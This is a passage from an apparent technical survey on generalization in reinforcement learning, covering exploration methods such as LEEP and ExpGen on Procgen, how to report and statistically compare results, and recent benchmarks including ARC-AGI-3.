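The policy that commits to one answer is optimal in training, and its first guess on a new picture is as accurate as any other policy's. It still does worse on new pictures because nothing in training required it to learn what to do after a mistake. Better image recognition would make mistakes rarer but wouldn't change how the agent responds to them.

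Random actions helped on CoinRun, but adding randomness everywhere isn't a reliable remedy. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching maze whose exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. An agent without memory should choose a side at random at the first junction and then keep turning the same way, which succeeds in half of all attempts. If there are 50 junctions and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of a wrong turn at each one after the first, it reaches either end in only 0.6 per cent of attempts. A long search needs an agent that acts randomly when it is unsure and consistently otherwise.

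Their algorithm, LEEP, is meant to do this by training four PPO policies, each on a different random sample of the training levels. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these probabilities so that they sum to 1. A penalty keeps the four policies close to the combined one. On a screen where the four disagree, the combined policy tries several actions.

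LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. As PPO trained on only 50 Maze levels, its return on new levels fell below that of the untrained network it started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

### Learning to search

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, tested how far an agent can overfit when it sees almost nothing. They gave the agent a memory and hid the walls and goal in Procgen's Maze, so it saw only its own position. After training on 128 levels, the agent solved about 85 per cent of them, but on new levels it did no better than the untrained policy in any of ten runs.

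The agent could identify a maze by testing which moves succeeded and which were blocked, then recall the route to the goal. Bertran and colleagues had pointed out that hiding the scenery doesn't remove this kind of clue. Following the wall on one side would have worked in new mazes as well as the training ones, but it takes longer, so recall earned more reward during training.

Zisselman and colleagues then replaced the reward for reaching the goal with one for exploring. At each step the agent earned the logarithm of the distance between its current screen and the second most similar screen from earlier in the episode. It therefore earned more for going somewhere new. They trained agents on 200 levels and measured the drop on new levels as a percentage of the training return:

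| Game | Usual reward | Exploration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

The drop was smaller with the exploration reward in every Procgen game except Ninja. The percentages aren't fully comparable, because an explorer that misses one corridor loses only a little of its score, while the usual agent loses all of it by missing the goal. An appendix to the paper also gives the drop for Maze as 7.7 per cent, not 1.7. Still, the exploring agents in Maze earned over 90 per cent of the exploration score of a wall-following rule, so they hadn't closed the gap by exploring equally badly on all levels.

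Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a policy trained without the game's reward can't store information about where the rewards were. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and don't develop a theory to support it.

An explorer that ignores the goal is no use by itself, so their method, ExpGen, combines one with ten PPO networks trained on the usual reward. During the test it works as follows:

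1. Each of the ten networks picks an action.
2. If enough of them pick the same one (six for Maze, eight for Heist), the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps, usually one or two. The random length keeps the agent from bouncing between the same two places.

With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83 per cent of new Maze levels and 74 per cent of new Heist levels. Judging by its scores, PPO solved 56 per cent in Maze and 24 per cent in Heist.

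### More exploration in training or during the test

EDE and ExpGen both use exploration to improve generalization. EDE's results are evidence that an agent benefits from visiting more states in training, while ExpGen's results are evidence that it benefits from searching when it is unsure on a new level. The table gives training scores before the slash and scores on new levels after it.

| Game | PPO | EDE | ExpGen |
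|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 3.4 | 9.6 / 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 / 2.4 | 7.2 / 1.5 | 9.4 / 7.4 |
| Miner | 11.3 / 7.8 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 9.0 / 8.0 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 / 2.2 | 15.9 / 13.3 | 5.8 / 2.9 |
| BigFish | 8.9 / 2.9 | 27.5 / 22.1 | 7.0 / 6.0 |
| Plunder | 9.4 / 7.8 | 8.2 / 4.9 | 5.8 / 5.5 |

The two methods do well in mostly different games. EDE scored 13.3 on new levels of Dodgeball, although Zisselman and colleagues describe it as a game in which every method they knew of still did badly. EDE did worse than PPO on Maze and Heist, where ExpGen did best. Neither method helped on Plunder. The two use different learning algorithms, so the differences in their results aren't due to exploration alone.

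The evidence for searching during the test is cleaner, because researchers can keep the trained networks fixed and change only how the agent uses them. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced ExpGen's exploration policy with random actions, its score on new Maze levels fell from 8.2 to 6.2. An ensemble that acts at random when its members disagree is thus only slightly better than PPO, and most of ExpGen's gain came from searching well. More training probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since PPO still scored only 5.8 after twice as many steps.

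Keshari ran a simpler check, comparing scores when the agent samples its actions with scores when it always takes the most likely one. On new levels, sampling scored higher on Heist (2.88 against 0.45) and CoinRun (5.72 against 3.57) but lower on FruitBot (22.89 against 25.79). Sampling lets a stuck agent try something else, which may explain the gains, although Keshari did not isolate this as the cause. On Heist, sampling was still no better than random play, so it only undid the harm of repeatedly choosing wrong actions.

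This may also explain part of EDE's poor result on Heist. According to Keshari, EDE's released code picks a random action only 5 per cent of the time during evaluation. An agent that explored widely in training might still get stuck on new levels if it explores little there.

The small-grid experiments show convincingly how exploring more in training helps, but not how much it matters in larger games. Zisselman and colleagues came closer to measuring this in Maze, where they trained a single PPO agent on a mixture of the usual reward and the exploration reward. With the best mixture, the agent did better than plain PPO on new levels but worse than ExpGen. In Maze at least, searching during the test seems to matter more than exploring more in training.

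Searching during the test has limits. Zisselman and colleagues set ExpGen's agreement threshold, the number of networks that must choose the same action, separately for each game. In five games, including CoinRun and StarPilot, they set it to one, which in effect turns the exploration policy off. A wrong turn in a maze only wastes time, but a wrong move in other games can end the episode, and on a physical machine it could cause an accident. Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding estimates of each action's advantage so that the agent can rule out dangerous moves before it explores. ExpGen also requires training eleven networks instead of one.

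More recent work on Maze and Heist combines the two kinds of exploration. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* collected 4,000 demonstrations from people on 200 levels and trained networks to imitate them. Some of the people had a restricted view, so they had to explore instead of planning a route. Networks that imitated either group did about equally well on the training levels of Maze, but those that imitated the restricted players generalized better, so a higher training score can't explain their advantage. But the restricted players' demonstrations are longer and show them searching, so they may have helped by covering more states, by teaching the network to search, or both.

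### Testing an agent's coverage

An evaluator can first test the agent on its training levels, where a failure can't be due to an unfamiliar layout. The evaluator takes random actions for the first 10 or 20 steps, then hands control to the frozen agent and compares its return with the usual one. As in the robot tests, the evaluator leaves out hopeless starts and uses a comparison agent, here one trained with varied starts, to find out how much of the loss was avoidable. A large avoidable loss means the agent depends on its usual routes.

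Repeating this with copies of the agent saved during training can show why. If the return after a random start never rises, the agent probably never learned about those states. If it rises and then falls while the ordinary training return stays high, the agent has probably formed a habit like the one in the icy maze. Counting the states visited over all of training would miss this second problem, so the last part of training should also have its own count.

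The evaluator can run the same frozen agent on held-out levels in three ways: taking the most likely action, sampling from the policy, and switching to an exploration policy whenever the agent keeps returning to the same state. If sampling or switching raises the return, the agent was losing reward by persisting with wrong actions. If neither does, and the agent performs well from random starts on its training levels, then too little exploration, whether during training or at test time, is probably not the main problem.

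## Reporting a result and judging someone else's

A score on new levels means little unless the reader knows how many levels the agent trained on, how long it trained, and how the evaluator chose which agent to test. The same details help when judging someone else's claim.

### What to report

A complete report covers six things:

1. The training levels: their number and source, the seeds if a generator made them, and whether each training run had its own set.
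2. The training: the algorithm, the network, the number of steps, and the rule for choosing which saved copy of the agent to test.
3. The held-out levels: their number and source, and anything besides the seed that differs from training. Any validation levels need a separate entry.
4. The test: whether the agent's parameters stayed frozen, how it picked its actions, how many episodes it played on each level, and what counted as a success.
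5. The repeats: the number of training runs, with the scores of each.
6. The scores: the mean return on training levels and on held-out levels, the gap, and what random play earns on both sets.

The definition of success can change how good a result looks. Arimura and colleagues' best Mario agent completed 85.5 per cent of new levels within ten attempts. An agent with an 18 per cent chance of completing any level on each attempt would get about the same score, if its attempts were independent.

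Most of the necessary information fits in two sentences. For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues could have written: "PPO agents with the IMPALA network, trained for 256 million steps on 500 generated levels, solved 99.2 per cent of episodes on those levels and 80.3 per cent on new levels from the same generator. These are averages over five runs, each with its own training set, and every score comes from 10,000 episodes with the parameters frozen."

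### Why both scores are necessary

An agent can have a smaller gap between its training and test scores than another agent and still do worse on new levels. Suppose agent A solves 60 per cent of its training levels and 58 per cent of new ones, while agent B solves 99 per cent and 90 per cent. The gap is 2 points for A and 9 for B, but B's success rate on new levels is 32 points higher, so B is the better choice for playing the game.

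The gap is still useful for deciding what to do next. B has almost nothing left to gain on its training levels, so the best hope is to improve its performance on new ones, for example by adding training levels or regularization. A fails on 40 per cent of its training levels, so it probably needs more training, a larger network or a better algorithm before overfitting becomes the main concern.

### Sampling error in the test

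An agent's test score depends partly on which levels happen to be in the test. If its true success rate is p and it plays one episode on each of n independently drawn levels, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.8 and n = 100 levels, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 levels it is 0.4 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from about 72 to 88 per cent with 100 levels and from about 79 to 81 per cent with 10,000.

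If one agent solves 88 of 100 levels and another solves 80 of 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 5 percentage points if the agents play different levels. Testing both agents on the same levels and comparing them level by level usually reduces this error, because neither can benefit from an easier set.

The calculation requires independent levels, and repeated episodes on the same level aren't independent. If an agent always wins some levels and always loses the others, playing each of 100 levels 100 times gives 10,000 episodes but leaves the standard error at 4 points.

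### Variation between training runs

The formula above describes one trained agent. A claim about a training method also has to allow for chance during training, since two runs with the same settings can produce agents of very different quality. If true success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each of N runs has its own n test levels, the standard error of the average is

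SE = √( (σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / N )

Suppose σ is 8 points and the average success rate is about 80 per cent:

| Training runs | Test levels per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2.0 points |

Training four times as many agents halves the standard error, while testing each agent on a hundred times as many levels barely reduces it. But a training run usually takes far more compute than a test episode.

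In practice, an evaluator can divide the standard deviation of the runs' measured scores, which already includes both kinds of error, by √N. But if every run uses the same test levels, an unusually easy set will raise all the scores, and more runs won't correct it. The same applies to a training set that every run shares.

With five runs, the interval should also be wider than two standard errors, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. Student's t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78, so the first row of the table becomes 80 plus or minus 11 points. For most comparisons, Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores but generally needs more data to give a tight interval. They suggest Student's t when the distribution of scores is suitable.

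### Combining scores from several games

A return of 10 is excellent in one game and terrible in another, so researchers normalize scores before averaging them:

x = (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

R is the agent's return, and R_low and R_high are two reference points for that game. On Atari these are usually the scores of random play and an average human player. If R_low is 3 and R_high is 10, a return of 6.5 becomes 0.5. Training and held-out returns need the same reference points, or the gap between them won't be meaningful.

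The mean of the normalized scores can depend largely on one or two games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) give the example of the Atari game James Bond, where two algorithms scored more than 50 times as high as the human reference. The median, by contrast, might not change even if an algorithm scored zero on almost half the games. Agarwal and colleagues also ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that a reliable median took 50 to 100 runs, while most published results came from three or five.

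They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which works as follows:

1. Put the normalized scores from every run of every game into one list and sort it.
2. Discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter.
3. Average the rest.

For example, the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 4.8 have a mean of 1.0, although seven of them are below that. The IQM, which is the mean of the middle four, is 0.55.

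To get a confidence interval, the evaluator randomly resamples each game's runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the IQM. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that this worked well with ten runs per game but gave too narrow an interval with three.

The IQM can hide overfitting because it ignores how low the lowest scores are. With five runs on each of 16 Procgen games, it discards the 20 lowest scores. If an agent failed completely on new levels of four games, those 20 failures would affect the IQM no more than slightly low scores would. A report should therefore include the scores for each game too. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which keeps the failures visible. For the gap, it is safer to calculate each run's gap first, because subtracting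 one IQM from another may compare different runs.

Better statistics can change how a published comparison looks. In Raileanu and Fergus's study, DrAC averaged about 11 points more than Prioritized Level Replay on new Procgen levels, on a scale where PPO scores 100. When Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results from this study, they found only a 40 to 50 per cent chance that DrAC would beat Prioritized Level Replay on a randomly picked game. Both findings can be correct, because a few large wins can raise an average without making wins more frequent.

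### Common errors and their signs

Five errors can make a result about generalization misleading:

- Tuning settings on the test levels. The usual sign is a paper that compares many settings by their test scores and then reports the best of those scores, with no mention of validation levels. Cobbe and colleagues' plots of L2 penalties and dropout probabilities show test scores for each value, so the score at the best value is probably a little too high. The benefit of regularization itself is less doubtful, because it appeared across several methods.
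- Choosing the best saved copy by its test score. Look for words such as "best" or "peak", or for a score in a table that is higher than the end of the learning curve. If ten copies are equally good, with a true success rate of 80 per cent, and each plays 100 different levels, the best of the ten will score about 86 on average. Agarwal and colleagues found that an Atari algorithm called DER had ranked below another, CURL, largely because CURL's score came from a procedure that used a maximum. Scored in the same way, DER came out far ahead.
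- Letting training and test seeds overlap. The sign is a test range that includes the training seeds, or a generator with few possible levels, where different seeds may produce the same one. If a fifth of the test levels came from training, the CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels would seem to solve 73 per cent of new levels instead of 67, and their gap would shrink from 33 points to 26. An overlap of a few levels among thousands hardly matters.
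- Comparing agents that trained on different numbers of levels. This often happens when an author copies a rival's score from an earlier paper. On CoinRun, going from 100 to 500 training levels was worth almost 14 points on new levels, which an author could easily mistake for the effect of a new method. Different numbers of training steps cause similar problems.
- Calling a failure on a changed game a generalization gap. The sign is a test with new colours, physics or rules and no held-out levels from the original generator. DQN's collapse on altered Pong is an example.

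### Reading a recent paper

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, offer an unlimited supply of artificial control tasks as a "standardized and precise testbed for measuring generalization". They test PPO and two other continuous-control algorithms, TD3 and SAC, on these tasks. In each task, the state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A randomly generated network determines the best action in every state, and the agent earns more reward the closer its action is to the best one.

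When every training episode begins in a new random state, the agent has no fixed set of levels to memorize. The within-distribution test uses states from the same range, so a low score on it would suggest that the agent had not learned the task well. To measure a generalization gap, an evaluator would have to train the agent from a fixed set of, say, 100 starting states and then test it from others.

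The out-of-distribution test uses states with numbers below 0 or above 1, grouped by how far outside the range they are. The network that defines the best action still gives answers there, but the agent never saw those answers in training, so a falling score would be evidence of poor extrapolation rather than memorization. The design has a clear advantage over altered Atari games because the best action is known everywhere. A perfect score is therefore always possible, and the reader needn't wonder whether the task has become harder.

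The score also needs a baseline. It is 1 minus the average difference between the agent's action and the best one, and Pleiss and colleagues note that a policy can get 0.75 within the training range by always outputting 0.5. If an agent scored 0.95 inside the range and 0.80 outside it, that drop of 0.15 would cut its lead over 0.75 from 0.20 to 0.05. The constant policy's own score probably drops outside the range, since the network there tends to push the best actions towards 0 and 1. A reader should therefore look for the constant policy's score at each distance.

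Finally, results vary by chance because the program generates each task at random and each training run differs. Ten runs on one task would show how reliably an algorithm learns that task, but a claim about the size of the state space or the complexity of the best policy needs several tasks of each kind. With enough tasks and runs, these tests could show how quickly an algorithm's accuracy declines outside its training range, but not that it had memorized its training levels.

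### Which agents the findings apply to

Nearly all the experiments described so far used networks trained from scratch. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal from text, code and often images before it plays its first level, so the number of CoinRun levels that a network trained from scratch needs is weak evidence of how many a pretrained agent would need.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score for a completed level depends on the square of its efficiency, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for that level. In March 2026, the best of four frontier models scored 0.50 per cent.

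By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on an adapted test setup in ARC Prize's published results. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives its score on the standard setup as 70.3 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups using an earlier model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The 30-point difference therefore concerns how well the model can use what it has learned during a game, not how familiar the game is.

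Comparisons between models have to use the same setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9 per cent with the adapted setup, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent with the standard one. The setup explains part of the gap, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score.

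A score of 100 per cent on private games is strong evidence that an agent can handle games it has not practised, but it does not show that the generalization gap is zero. Calculating the gap requires a list of training levels, and outsiders don't know what a commercial model trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, but warns that a developer could still train a model on large numbers of generated lookalikes. It believes something similar happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

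Some agents trained partly by reinforcement learning are now tested in held-out environments too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry built on an open language model and not trained on the test games. It learned each game's rules by experimenting and writing notes. After six hours, one version switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning. The best version scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, but Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning helped on new games. The games also have at most seven kinds of action, so they are a limited guide to how such agents would handle unfamiliar websites or office software.
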